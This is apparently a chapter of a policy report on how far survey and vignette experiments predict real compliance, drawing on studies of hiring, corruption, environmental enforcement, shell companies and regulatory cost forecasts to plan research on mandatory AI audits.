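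Economists call the difference between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis*, note that it often leads researchers to overestimate what people would pay. In a narrower sense, the term covers only the part of the gap that arises because a hypothetical choice takes no money or effort to carry out. If that is the cause, the gap should widen as the real action becomes more demanding, and a study from China supports this. Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents in three provinces about land disputes. People who imagined a dispute said they would take legal action more often than people who had been through one actually did. The overstatement was largest for the most demanding steps, such as petitioning the government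 or going to court. However, some of the gap may come from other differences between people who have had a land dispute and those who have not.

*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) used a Hungarian survey from May 2022 that had asked people how likely they were to share their social media data with researchers under twelve sets of conditions. Nine months later, a research team asked the same people to share their data. Of the 769 who were eligible, 62% agreed and 21% finished. The largest group of dropouts, 24% of the sample, agreed before they knew how much work it was, then gave up after starting to download and upload their files.

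The survey answers still partly predicted behavior. Among people who had given the lowest score for willingness, 7.7% donated their data, compared with 34.7% of those who had given the highest, so even in the most willing group about two in three did not donate. The survey was worse at showing who would donate and why. Openness to new experience strongly predicted willingness but had no effect on donation. Education did not predict willingness, but fewer than 10% of the least educated donated, compared with more than 30% of university graduates, perhaps because the task required some technical skill.

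A company may likewise be willing to comply with an AI rule and still get stuck on the documentation. Kmetty and Stefkovics show that survey answers can mislead about how many people will act and which personal characteristics predict action. They did not test whether the conditions they varied, such as the payment, had the same effects on behaviour as on answers.

Hypothetical answers are a better guide to real choices when the real task is as simple as the question. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of survey question with people's behaviour in economic experiments. Hypothetical versions of the same experiments consistently correlated most strongly with that behaviour. That helps to identify who is more patient or generous than others, which is easier than predicting how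 many people will act.

### The wish to look good

In all four rows of the table, respondents overstated their willingness to be generous, whether by inviting, accepting, helping or giving somebody a second chance. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, would produce this pattern. So would the hypothetical setting, because generosity usually requires some sacrifice and a survey answer requires none.

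Petzold and Wolbring treat social desirability bias as a special form of hypothetical bias, in which respondents feel different expectations in a survey than in real life. The distinction still matters to survey designers because the remedies differ. A more anonymous questionnaire may make a recruiter more candid, but it does not make a manager feel the cost of an auditor.

The hiring studies are the clearest sign of social desirability bias. Discrimination by ethnic origin is illegal in Germany, and it disappeared when recruiters knew they were being studied. But two findings suggest that this bias is not the whole explanation. The survey also gave wrong results on education, where recruiters had nothing to hide. And the penalty for Turkish names was missing even among the third of recruiters who scored lowest on a scale of socially desirable answering. This second finding is less convincing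 than it looks, because the scale asks about general habits, such as always staying factual in an argument, and a recruiter could score low and still know better than to admit to discrimination.

The Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin, and politicians had fought over naturalisation for years. Survey respondents who compared two applicants for citizenship still showed about the same bias against Turks and Yugoslavs as voters had shown in secret ballots.

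The respondents' roles may explain why the Swiss were franker than the German recruiters. A citizen who says that Turkish applicants should not become Swiss is expressing an opinion, whereas a recruiter who turns down Turkish names is admitting to something unlawful on behalf of an employer, in a survey sent to the company's own address. A compliance officer who says that the company would skip a mandatory AI audit would also be admitting to something unlawful on the employer's behalf.

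### Effects that grow, shrink or disappear

The widest gap between survey answers and real behaviour concerns corrupt politicians. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) pooled experiments that told voters about a candidate's corruption. The candidate lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but about zero in field experiments, where voters received the information before a real election. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) likewise found no evidence overall that information campaigns shaped voting in six coordinated field experiments.

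Incerti attributes part of the difference between the survey and field results to social desirability and the lack of real consequences in surveys, and part to the field experiments. Voters may not read a leaflet about a mayor's corruption, whereas everyone in a survey reads the text. The effect on a voter who takes in the information probably lies between zero and 32 points.

Even a voter who reads the leaflet has other things to think about. Fu and Li put this into a simple model. A person judges an option A by adding up its K attributes, each multiplied by the weight it receives:

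V(A) = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_K u_K, where the weights α add up to 1.

A questionnaire usually shows fewer attributes of an option than people consider in real decisions, so each one gets a larger share of their attention. Suppose a vignette mentions only the audit and the fine, and a manager gives each a weight of 0.5. In the real decision, the manager also thinks about customers, competitors, staff time, the launch date, insurance and a pending lawsuit. If all eight count equally, the weight of the audit falls to 0.125. Making the audit one unit less attractive then lowers the option's score by 0.5 in the survey but by only 0.125 in the real decision, so the effect in the survey is four times as large.

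The model also allows an effect to change direction between a survey and real work, because people give more weight to whatever stands out. In a survey that lists a fine of several million next to an audit fee of a few thousand, the fine stands out. At work, the fee can stand out more, because it is due this quarter and the fine may never come. An audit can therefore look worthwhile in the survey but not in practice.

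Fu and Li infer from the model that an attribute's effect should shrink, or even reverse, as researchers add more attributes to a conjoint experiment. Data from earlier experiments and their own preregistered ones supported this. They don't claim attention is the only reason for a mismatch, but that explanation fits the Swiss case well, where the survey listed almost exactly the attributes voters had read about.

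Surveys do not always exaggerate. In the email experiment, Petzold and Wolbring varied the value of the scholarship, from €100 to €897 a month, and whether the intended recipient had a German or an Arabic name. The name had no significant effect in either group. The larger scholarship raised the share who pointed out the mistake by about 20 percentage points in the field (confidence interval roughly 3 to 38). In the survey, it raised the average answer by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

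The researchers count this as a match because the larger scholarship had a positive and significant effect in both. That is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but with 140 people in the field group, the study provides little evidence about its size. The survey effect may have been small because the average answer was already 8.9, which left hardly any room for an increase. A survey about AI rules could have the same problem. If 90% of managers say they would comply with a rule whatever the fine, their answers cannot show whether a higher fine would lead firms to comply when they would really have ignored the rule.

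### Which of these conditions an AI rule meets

Petzold and Wolbring sorted earlier validation studies by two features of the decision. Survey answers tended to match behaviour when people felt little social pressure to answer in a particular way, as when they chose a home or bought a used car. Answers also matched fairly well when doing the right thing took little effort, as with posting a lost letter. They matched poorly when the respectable answer was easy to give but hard to act on, as with hiring former offenders and in a paired study of firms that set up shell companies.

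Möller and Petzold have since extended this idea to 16 validation studies in a 2026 conference paper, *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* When the action required little sacrifice or social pressure was weak, vignettes often identified what drove behaviour even though they overstated how common it was. When the action required a large sacrifice and social pressure was strong, the vignettes got both wrong. Möller and Petzold give discrimination in hiring and compliance with regulation as examples of this second situation.

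The sixteen studies cover hiring, crime, travel, corporate compliance and privacy, so there are only a few in each field, and researchers choose which comparisons to run. Coppock and Green (2015) faced the same problem in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*. They found a strong correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field results, but warned that researchers had put the pairs together ad hoc and reported them selectively. The conditions that help surveys match real choices also tend to occur together. The Swiss voters had a familiar task, a choice that demanded little of them, the same information as in the survey and a secret ballot, so the study does not show which of these was essential. Familiarity alone is not enough, because the German recruiters chose applicants for a living and the survey still failed to match their real choices.

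An audit duty for AI companies meets few of these conditions. Some compliance officers have arranged audits of financial or security systems, but few have commissioned an audit of an AI model. An audit is also expensive, since the company has to pay the auditor, give up staff time and perhaps delay a launch. Companies subject to a real duty will also have different information from survey respondents, because a statute comes with far more explanation than a vignette.

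Where companies must publish their audit reports, as in Illinois, reputation matters in both the real decision and the survey, so survey answers may be closer to real choices. A company that quietly concludes that the rule does not apply to it faces no such pressure, but its compliance officer would be reluctant to tell a researcher so. Managers may also answer strategically to influence the rule, a motive that the students and recruiters in these studies did not have.

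Some decisions around an AI rule look much more like the Swiss referendums. Suppose a state has to approve AI auditors, and officials judge each applicant from a short standard form listing qualifications, experience and financial ties to developers. The officials have little at stake in saying yes or no, and researchers can copy the form exactly. A paired conjoint with the officials who will judge applicants could predict fairly well which attributes will influence their decisions, though probably not what share of applicants they will approve. A lawyer who decides from a product description whether a rule covers the product is in a similar position, as long as the employer's interests do not bias the answer.

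None of these validation studies concerns an AI rule, and a good study of one would need a rule that covers many firms. Researchers could show firms the text of a new duty, vary one feature such as a reminder about the deadline, and record what the firms say they will do. They could then vary the same feature in the regulator's letters to other firms and count the filings. If about half of the firms comply, the survey and the field test would each need roughly 1,570 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between the survey effect and the real one. A broad law on automated hiring tools might cover enough firms, but a law on the most advanced AI models would not.

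## Penalties and inspections in hypothetical cases and in the field

A regulator who wants companies to obey an AI rule can raise the fine, inspect more often or publish the names of offenders. Criminologists have used hypothetical cases to study what deters business managers, and other researchers have studied how companies responded to real inspections and fines. In one project, researchers gave the same firms both a survey and a real test.

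### What managers say about breaking environmental law

Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, asked American respondents to imagine themselves as Lee, a manager at a fictional company. In one story, Lee takes part in ignoring a compliance order from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the other, the company discharges toxins into a local waterway at 200% above the permitted level. Respondents rated the chance that they would act as Lee did, from 0 (no chance at all) to 10 (100%).

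The researchers randomly varied Lee's rank, whether Lee gave or received the instruction, how the industry was doing, how much ethics counted in management decisions and whether the company had joined a voluntary EPA programme. They also varied the company's internal controls, such as a hotline, ethics training or random audits, and whether it had dismissed, severely reprimanded or taken no action against an employee it caught breaking environmental rules.

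The researchers asked each respondent to estimate how likely the manager's actions were to lead to arrest, a lawsuit or a regulatory investigation, and how serious the consequences would be. They combined these estimates into a scale of formal sanctions. They did not vary the legal penalty or the chance of a government inspection. A second scale, of informal sanctions, covered losing the respect of business associates, losing the job and damaging future job prospects. The study is best known for finding that credible legal sanctions and discovery by people who matter to the manager deter offending. This finding therefore rests on correlations between answers that the same person gave in one questionnaire.

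The table shows the results from the model that includes every factor at once. An odds ratio below 1 means that respondents were less willing to offend. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Factor | Assigned at random? | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal sanctions seem more certain and severe (one standard deviation) | No | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.97 |
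| Informal sanctions seem more certain and severe (one standard deviation) | No | 0.49 | 0.29 to 0.83 |
| Company dismissed an offender instead of doing nothing | Yes | 0.61 | 0.22 to 1.65 |
| Company reprimanded an offender instead of doing nothing | Yes | 0.52 | 0.18 to 1.49 |
| Random internal audits instead of an ethics code | Yes | 0.71 | 0.20 to 2.55 |

Respondents reported some chance of offending in about 30% of cases. Starting from 30%, an odds ratio of 0.57 gives a share of about 20%, and one of 0.49 gives about 17%. These differences are large, but the sanctions may not have caused them. A scrupulous manager may refuse to pollute and also regard a lawsuit as a catastrophe. A regulator who made lawsuits more likely would not change that manager's behaviour.

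The company policies, which the researchers did assign at random, had no significant effect. But their odds ratios are about as far below 1 as those for perceived sanctions, and the intervals are very wide. Dismissing an offender could have lowered willingness from 30% to 9% or raised it to 41%. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have shown stronger effects, so the result doesn't show that internal discipline is useless.

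The samples were small because few of those contacted took part. Of 48 manufacturing companies that the researchers contacted, three agreed to distribute the survey and one later withdrew, which left 70 respondents in steel and in pulp and paper. For a second sample, the researchers wrote to a commercial list of 7,292 environmental decision-makers. Of the 5,919 whose letters arrived, 717 logged in and 91 entered the final analysis. The researchers looked up the employers of 46 respondents and found 27 at private consulting firms and only three at other profit-making businesses. Many of these "managers" probably advised companies on compliance instead of running a plant.

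The two samples also produced different results. Among the manufacturers, formal sanctions were significant (odds ratio 0.51) but informal sanctions were not (0.65). In the second sample, informal sanctions were significant (0.37) but formal sanctions were not (0.90). With so few respondents, these differences could easily be due to chance. But a regulator who had surveyed only one group would have recommended legal penalties or peer pressure depending on the group.

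Informal sanctions seemed to deter respondents less when they thought the offence might help their careers. Among respondents who saw no career benefit, the predicted probability of offending fell from 31% to 6% as informal sanctions went from one standard deviation below average to one above. Among those who put the chance of a career benefit at 5 out of 10, it fell only from 47% to 30%. The evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.07), but it makes sense that fear of colleagues' disapproval would deter someone less if they expected a promotion.

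In 82% of the toxic-release cases and 58% of the defied-order cases, respondents said there was no chance that they would act as Lee did. Since most answers were zero, the researchers counted every rating of 1 or more the same, so the results measure whether respondents admitted any willingness to offend. That is a sensible way to analyse such data, but it gives no estimate of how often managers would offend.

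In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues used the same method to test whether professionals' views of regulators' fairness and of the law's legitimacy predict corporate behaviour. They found that both mattered. An official who compares only penalties may therefore miss part of what influences managers.

### Codes of conduct at one multinational

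A larger experiment in 2015 did randomise what managers read. Researchers recruited 1,005 managers at a European multinational, 22% of those they invited, and gave most of them one of ten versions of a code of conduct for a fictional company. All versions contained the same rules, but some had pictures or examples, and others had a foreword from top management or a channel for reporting misconduct. A control group of 95 managers received no code. Everyone then rated how likely they were to behave improperly in four situations, involving a luxury trip, travel expenses, inside information and a business dinner.

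On a combined scale from 4 to 24, managers without a code averaged 7.6 and those with one averaged 6.6. The difference of about 1 point (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.8) equals about 0.3 standard deviations. McNamara and colleagues found no such effect among software engineers, but their study was much smaller, and its control group also read that the company valued ethics. The multinational's managers had also just completed a short training exercise on the code, so the experiment measured their responses minutes after they studied the rules.

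The experiment is less informative about punishment. One version of the code had a foreword stressing sanctions, and another had a foreword stressing guidance and company values. The two groups averaged 6.63 and 6.52, a gap of 0.11 points with a standard error of about 0.5, so the data give no reason to prefer either foreword. The researchers still concluded that guidance works better than threats, since only the guidance version differed significantly from having no code.

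Managers who had attended specific compliance training, such as a course on antitrust law, also gave more compliant answers. This association shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for region, job, rank and other characteristics. The training was not randomly assigned, and companies tend to send particular kinds of employees on particular courses.

### Inspectors, fines and auditors

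Studies of real enforcement record what plants actually did, but inspectors rarely choose plants at random. They visit the dirtiest ones most often, so a simple comparison of plants inspected more and less often can make inspections look useless or even harmful.

Researchers who follow the same plants over time can reduce this problem, and most find that enforcement works. Simpson and colleagues summarise several such studies. Laplante and Rilstone found that both inspections and the threat of inspection lowered emissions from pulp and paper mills in Quebec. Nadeau found that the EPA's actions shortened the time plants spent out of compliance. Cohen found that the US Coast Guard's inspections and monitoring reduced spills, and that the frequency of inspection mattered more than the severity of the penalty.

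*Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs 2007) found little evidence in company-level data that either punitive or cooperative approaches deter offences. The 70 manufacturing respondents in the vignette study came out of the same research project. Managers who feared legal sanctions said they would offend less, but the companies' records showed little sign that sanctions prevented further offences.

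Both results can be true. The records cover what happened after a company was sanctioned, while the vignettes concern the prospect of a sanction. The vignette scale also included arrest of and lawsuits against the manager personally, while regulators mostly act against companies. When the researchers tried a scale of sanctions against the firm instead, it predicted managers' answers less strongly and less consistently.

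In a meta-analysis of corporate deterrence, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and two colleagues found that single measures, such as a new law or a penalty, had small or inconsistent effects, while combinations of measures deterred offending more reliably. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised their diligence and the number of useful studies they had found, but pointed to limits in the evidence for most of their tests. A combination may also look effective because the regulators who can afford one are better funded and more competent.

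Experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat avoid the problem of inspectors' choices. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent technicians repeated some measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

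Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the central payment, the random assignment or the repeated measurements caused most of the improvement.

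The same team also ran an experiment in Gujarat that doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The team attributed the weak effect to targeting, because the regulator was already sending its own inspectors to the plants it suspected most, and the additional random visits found fewer extreme violators. The value of another inspection therefore depends on which plant is inspected, and a vignette that reads only "inspections will double" leaves that out.

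A survey would probably not have discovered the false readings, because the auditors and the plants both had an interest in hiding them and the regulator had no accurate measurements of its own to compare them with.

### The same firms, a survey and a false customer

The closest paired test of a survey against real compliance concerns shell companies, which usually produce nothing and which criminals can use to hide who owns money or property. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires the firms that set up companies to identify their customers. For *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) posed as consultants who wanted to incorporate confidentially, to test whether these firms do so.

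Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* summarises the results. The team invented 21 customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. In the placebo version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Other versions mentioned the FATF's identification rules or possible legal penalties, offered to pay extra for confidentiality, or described a customer whose profile suggested a terrorism risk. The table gives the percentage of emails to firms outside the United States that produced each result.

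| Email | Emails sent | No reply | Refused | Asked for full identification | Asked for partial identification | Asked for none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Mentions FATF rules | 391 | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| Mentions rules and penalties | 383 | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |
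| Suggests terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

Mentioning penalties did not make firms more careful. The share that asked for full identification was 2.9 percentage points lower than under the placebo (95% confidence interval about −7 to +1). Zimmerman describes this as a fall in compliance, though the difference in these simple percentages could be due to chance. The data do rule out an improvement of more than about 1 or 2 points.

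Whether these treatments improved compliance depends on what counts as compliance. The terrorism profile reduced offers of a company without any identification by about 3 points, but it also reduced requests for full identification, and the share of firms that did not reply rose by 13 points. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, had a similar effect. Offers without any identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, while the share of firms that asked for full identification stayed at 0.4%. Zimmerman counts both treatments as improving compliance. However, a firm that ignores a suspicious email has avoided breaking the rule on that occasion without showing that it checks its customers.

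Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed 2,161 of these requests, sent to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. They also found that the prompts had few effects overall, but firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in other countries and responded to mentions of international law. The researchers had planned to compare types of country before they ran the experiment, so this pattern is less likely to be an accident of searching through the data. They explain it by saying that the surrounding institutions in tax havens make firms pay attention to the rules.

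They also compared firms' behaviour with the grades the FATF gave each country for its laws. The grades explained less than 4% of the variation among firms for the rule on identifying a company's real owners, and almost none for two related rules, so an official who relied on the statutes alone would have learned very little about what firms did.

After the emails, the researchers invited the same firms to take part in a survey experiment with similar treatments, this time telling them that it was research and asking for their consent. *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation* (Findley, Laney and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey and the field experiment led to different substantive conclusions. The researchers attribute this partly to social desirability bias and partly to selection, meaning that the firms that agreed to answer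 differed from those that did not.

Differences in who responds can distort a survey's result even if everyone answers honestly. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 firms follow the rules and 500 sell anonymous companies. If 20% of the compliant firms and 5% of the others answer a survey, the sample contains 100 compliant firms and 25 noncompliant ones, so noncompliant firms make up 20% of the sample although they are 50% of all firms. Now suppose a warning about penalties persuades a fifth of the noncompliant firms to follow the rules and has no effect on the rest. The true effect across all firms is 10 percentage points, but the survey estimate is 4. Random assignment within the survey does not correct this, because firms decide whether to answer before the computer assigns them a version.

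The field experiment had less of this problem because firms did not know they were taking part. But it is hard to tell why a firm did not reply to an email. The firm may have been suspicious of the customer or busy, or the message may have gone to a spam folder.

The field experiment is also a limited test of penalties because the warning came from a supposed customer, not from a regulator with the power to impose a fine. A customer who mentions the penalties and still wants secrecy may simply seem well informed. The reminder of the rules changed little, but this result does not show how firms would respond if their government began to fine them. The effect of naming the IRS, an agency that American firms know and have reason to fear, suggests that the identity of the enforcer may matter more than the existence of a rule.

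### Fines, inspections and publicity for AI rules

Vignettes are best suited to comparing penalties that a manager can picture in detail. Consider a company that cares only about money and must decide whether to skip a mandatory AI audit. It complies if

cost of the audit < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose the audit costs $300,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the most that Illinois allows for an initial violation. The company complies only if it thinks the chance of paying the penalty is above 30%. If the chance is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $6 million. When a vignette varies only the penalty, managers have to guess the chance of paying it, so researchers should state that chance and vary it separately.

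In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of being fined, but Cohen's findings on spills suggest that companies respond more to the chance. A vignette could test whether managers' answers show the same pattern. It is harder to predict what chance managers will expect once the law is in force, since they will learn it from experience. If enforcement is as weak as it has been under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, a vignette that states a 30% chance will greatly overestimate compliance.

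Inspections need a field test, because their effect depends on whom the regulator visits and what the inspectors can detect. An agency with too few staff to inspect every company in the first year could set the order of visits by lottery and compare companies that know their date with those still waiting for one. The Gujarat results suggest adding targeted visits to the random ones. A survey would still help with preparation by asking engineers which records an inspector would find in a visit next week and how long they would need to assemble the rest.

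Managers' fear of informal consequences makes publicity look promising, but Simpson and colleagues measured that fear but did not vary it. A better vignette experiment would randomly assign managers to read that the regulator publishes nothing, the name of a company that skips its audit, or the names of both the company and the responsible executive. If 30% of managers would skip the audit without publicity, the experiment would need about 290 people per version, or 870 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. That is more than five times the number in the environmental study.

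Some evidence suggests that the personal consequences are real. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, whom Simpson and colleagues cite, studied 788 US companies that faced federal enforcement for financial misrepresentation and found that 93% of the executives identified as responsible lost their jobs. But the study covers only companies that the government caught. Publicity works only if somebody detects the violation, so an agency that spends its whole budget on a public register instead of inspections may have nothing to list there.

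Officials also have to decide who chooses and pays the auditor, and surveying companies would probably give them the wrong answer. Illinois requires the developer to hire the auditor, just as the plants in Gujarat hired theirs before the reform. Executives would have good reason to say they prefer an auditor they know, and auditors would be unlikely to admit that they soften their findings to keep a client. A regulator can check more directly by having a second team repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests without telling the auditors which ones.

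## What firms forecast and what they did when earlier rules changed

Executives who tell a regulator that they should go on choosing their own auditor may be answering strategically, to influence any policy the survey informs. This differs from hypothetical bias, which arises because respondents don't have to act on their answers. Researchers have compared what officials and companies predicted about earlier rules with what happened, which gives some idea of how far such forecasts go wrong.

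### Answers that might change the rule

Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, call a survey question consequential if respondents believe their answers might influence a decision they care about. They argue that economists should treat answers to such questions like votes or purchases, which people use to get what they want. If the answer can't change anything, or the respondent doesn't care about the outcome, the respondent has no reason to prefer one answer over another, and economic theory can't predict the response. Carson and Groves think most policy surveys are consequential, because few people would expect an agency to pay for a survey and then ignore it.

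People can still answer a survey honestly when their answers affect the outcome. Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build one particular water project and charge every household $250 for it. Their answers can only raise or lower the chance of that project at that price, so they do best to tell the truth. In a similar case in Rhode Island, officials surveyed residents about a water supply issue and later held a binding vote on it. At $250, 48% were in favour in the survey and 46% in the vote.

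Respondents no longer benefit from telling the truth when their answer commits them to nothing or can influence the price. People who might want a new product benefit from saying they would buy it, because that makes a launch more likely and they can decide later. For a product already on sale, they benefit from seeming more sensitive to price than they are. According to Carson and Groves, surveys tend to err in these directions. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) tested the theory in a field experiment on voting for a public good, and the results were consistent with it. The experiment studied voters, though, and companies often have much more money at stake.

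A company facing a costly rule is likely to overstate the cost. Suppose the audit costs $300,000 a year, but the company says in a survey that it would cost $900,000 and force a product off the market. If this lowers the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point, the exaggeration is worth $3,000 a year to the company. The lie would be hard to prove, and the company could say that it would comply at ruinous expense, or leave, without admitting that it might break the law.

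Companies that would gain from the rule have the opposite incentive. An audit firm hoping for new clients has reason to call the duty cheap and workable. A large developer that already has a compliance department might do the same if the cost would fall harder on smaller rivals. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, mention the chemical company du Pont, which owned patents on promising substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Du Pont may have seen the phase-out of CFCs as a chance to win market share.

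Whether firms overstate or understate a cost also depends on how the regulator will use the figure. Harrington and colleagues cite a model by Kwerel in which firms understate the cost of cutting pollution if the regulator will charge a fee for pollution, because a low fee then looks sufficient. If the regulator will instead issue a limited number of tradable permits, firms overstate the cost to get more permits. Fines for skipping an AI audit would work like the fee, so an official who plans to base the fine on companies' reported audit costs should expect low figures. If the regulator expects to catch one in twenty companies that skip the audit, the fine has to be about twenty times the audit cost to deter them. Companies that report a cost of $100,000 instead of $300,000 would then lower the fine that looks sufficient from $6 million to $2 million.

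Companies can still answer strategically in a conjoint experiment. Carson and Groves show that when respondents choose among three or more options, honesty may no longer be their best strategy. Suppose a company would most like to have no rule, would accept self-assessment, and least wants an outside audit. If it believes the government has already decided to regulate, it may choose self-assessment over no rule because it expects answering "no rule" to have no effect. The researchers would then overestimate how much companies like self-assessment.

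Earlier questions can also affect later answers. Managers who have just read about a $100,000 audit might reject the same audit at $300,000 because they infer from the first price that somebody can supply it for less. That would violate the assumption that each choice is independent of earlier ones.

Surveys may estimate the difference between two options more accurately than the response to either one. Carson and Groves cite work by Lusk and Schroeder on a private good, in which a survey and an experiment gave similar values for changes in the product's features but different values for the product as a whole. If the same is true of companies and rules, an official could put more trust in the difference between firms' survey responses to annual and biennial audits than in the share of firms that say they would leave.

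Many overestimates of compliance costs are probably honest mistakes. A proposed rule may change or fail, so a company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting it. Harrington and colleagues suggest that an analyst who needs a figure may use the price of equipment already on the market.

### Environmental and safety rules

Harrington and colleagues (2000) compared forecasts with later estimates of the actual direct cost of 28 rules, most of them on the environment or workplace safety. The total cost forecast was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. In an earlier version of the study, they counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the actual cost, so small misses do not explain the pattern.

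These forecasts came from regulators, although agencies take much of their cost data from industry. There is less evidence on companies' own predictions. The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett reported in 1980 that EPA forecasts of capital spending had ranged from 26% below to 156% above what industries later spent, and that industry's own overestimates were somewhat larger. In the most famous case, sulphur dioxide, early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 for each ton of emissions avoided, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. This comparison exaggerates the typical error because it sets the highest early estimate against a market price.

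The average hides very different stories, as these examples from Harrington and colleagues show.

| Rule and year of forecast | What firms did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride at work, 1974 | Adopted a new production process that came on the market within a year | Direct cost 20–25% of the forecast |
| CFC phase-out, 1986 | Switched to substitutes, including one that nobody could yet produce commercially in 1986 | Cheaper than forecast |
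| Coke oven emissions at work, 1975 | Often failed to comply fully | Total spending far below the forecast, but each unit of reduction cost more |
| Lead at work, 1978 | Gave workers protective gear instead of re-engineering plants | Total cost below the forecast, with lead levels still over the limit in 1994 |
| Ban on the pesticide aldicarb, 1988 | Switched to the expected substitutes, which worked much less well | Cost above the forecast |
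| Vehicle inspection, 1992 | Repaired cars at slightly more than the forecast cost | Emissions fell much less than expected |

Cheaper technology is the usual explanation for overestimates, some of which have been very large. When US officials set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they had an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to limit the damage and destroyed three animals. A survey taken before the limit could not have recorded those methods, because most farmers had not yet had a reason to look for them.

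The coke oven case shows that a total cost below the forecast is not necessarily good news. Suppose an agency expects 100 companies to buy an audit for $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If the audit really costs $300,000 and only 40 companies buy one, they spend $12 million. The agency has overestimated the total even though it underestimated the price, because 60 companies did not buy an audit. Harrington and colleagues found that the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. Much of the error in their totals came from misjudging how much pollution the rules would remove, partly because some firms did not comply.

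The process of writing rules also makes overestimates of cost more likely. Companies complain when an official estimate is too low, but hardly anyone complains when it is too high, so overestimates last longer. Agencies also often soften a rule just before they issue it without recalculating the cost. Time to prepare can also lower costs. Industry spent the two years of debate over the CFC rule searching for alternatives, and Harrington and colleagues think an immediate ban might have cost roughly as much as first forecast.

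Later reviews found a weaker pattern. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Unit costs were probably below the forecast for at least some firms under four of the rules, and above it under at least two. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton declined to say whether the agency's forecasts are generally too high or too low.

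They were much surer that the EPA had mispredicted what firms would do, which happened for 10 of the 13 rules. The agency expected most car factories to meet a limit on paint fumes by installing expensive equipment to clean the exhaust, but manufacturers had their suppliers reformulate the paint and used the new formulas across all their plants. Some paper mills avoided part of the cost of a water-pollution rule by making less bleached paper. The agency also expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to a cleaner standard within ten years, but they rebuilt 6%, apparently preferring to run old engines for longer. A railway could have truthfully told a survey that its rebuilt engines would meet the standard, and that answer would not have shown how few it would rebuild.

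Discounting companies' cost forecasts by a historical average can mislead. If half of all forecasts are double the true cost and the rest are half of it, the errors are symmetrical, but the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.25, which looks like a bias of 25%. The rules that researchers have studied are also unusual. Half of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern two emissions programmes for power plants, which report unusually detailed data, and none covers a duty to document or audit something.

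### Internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

The closest precedent for a compulsory AI audit may come from accounting. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the act required managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors to give their own opinion on those controls.

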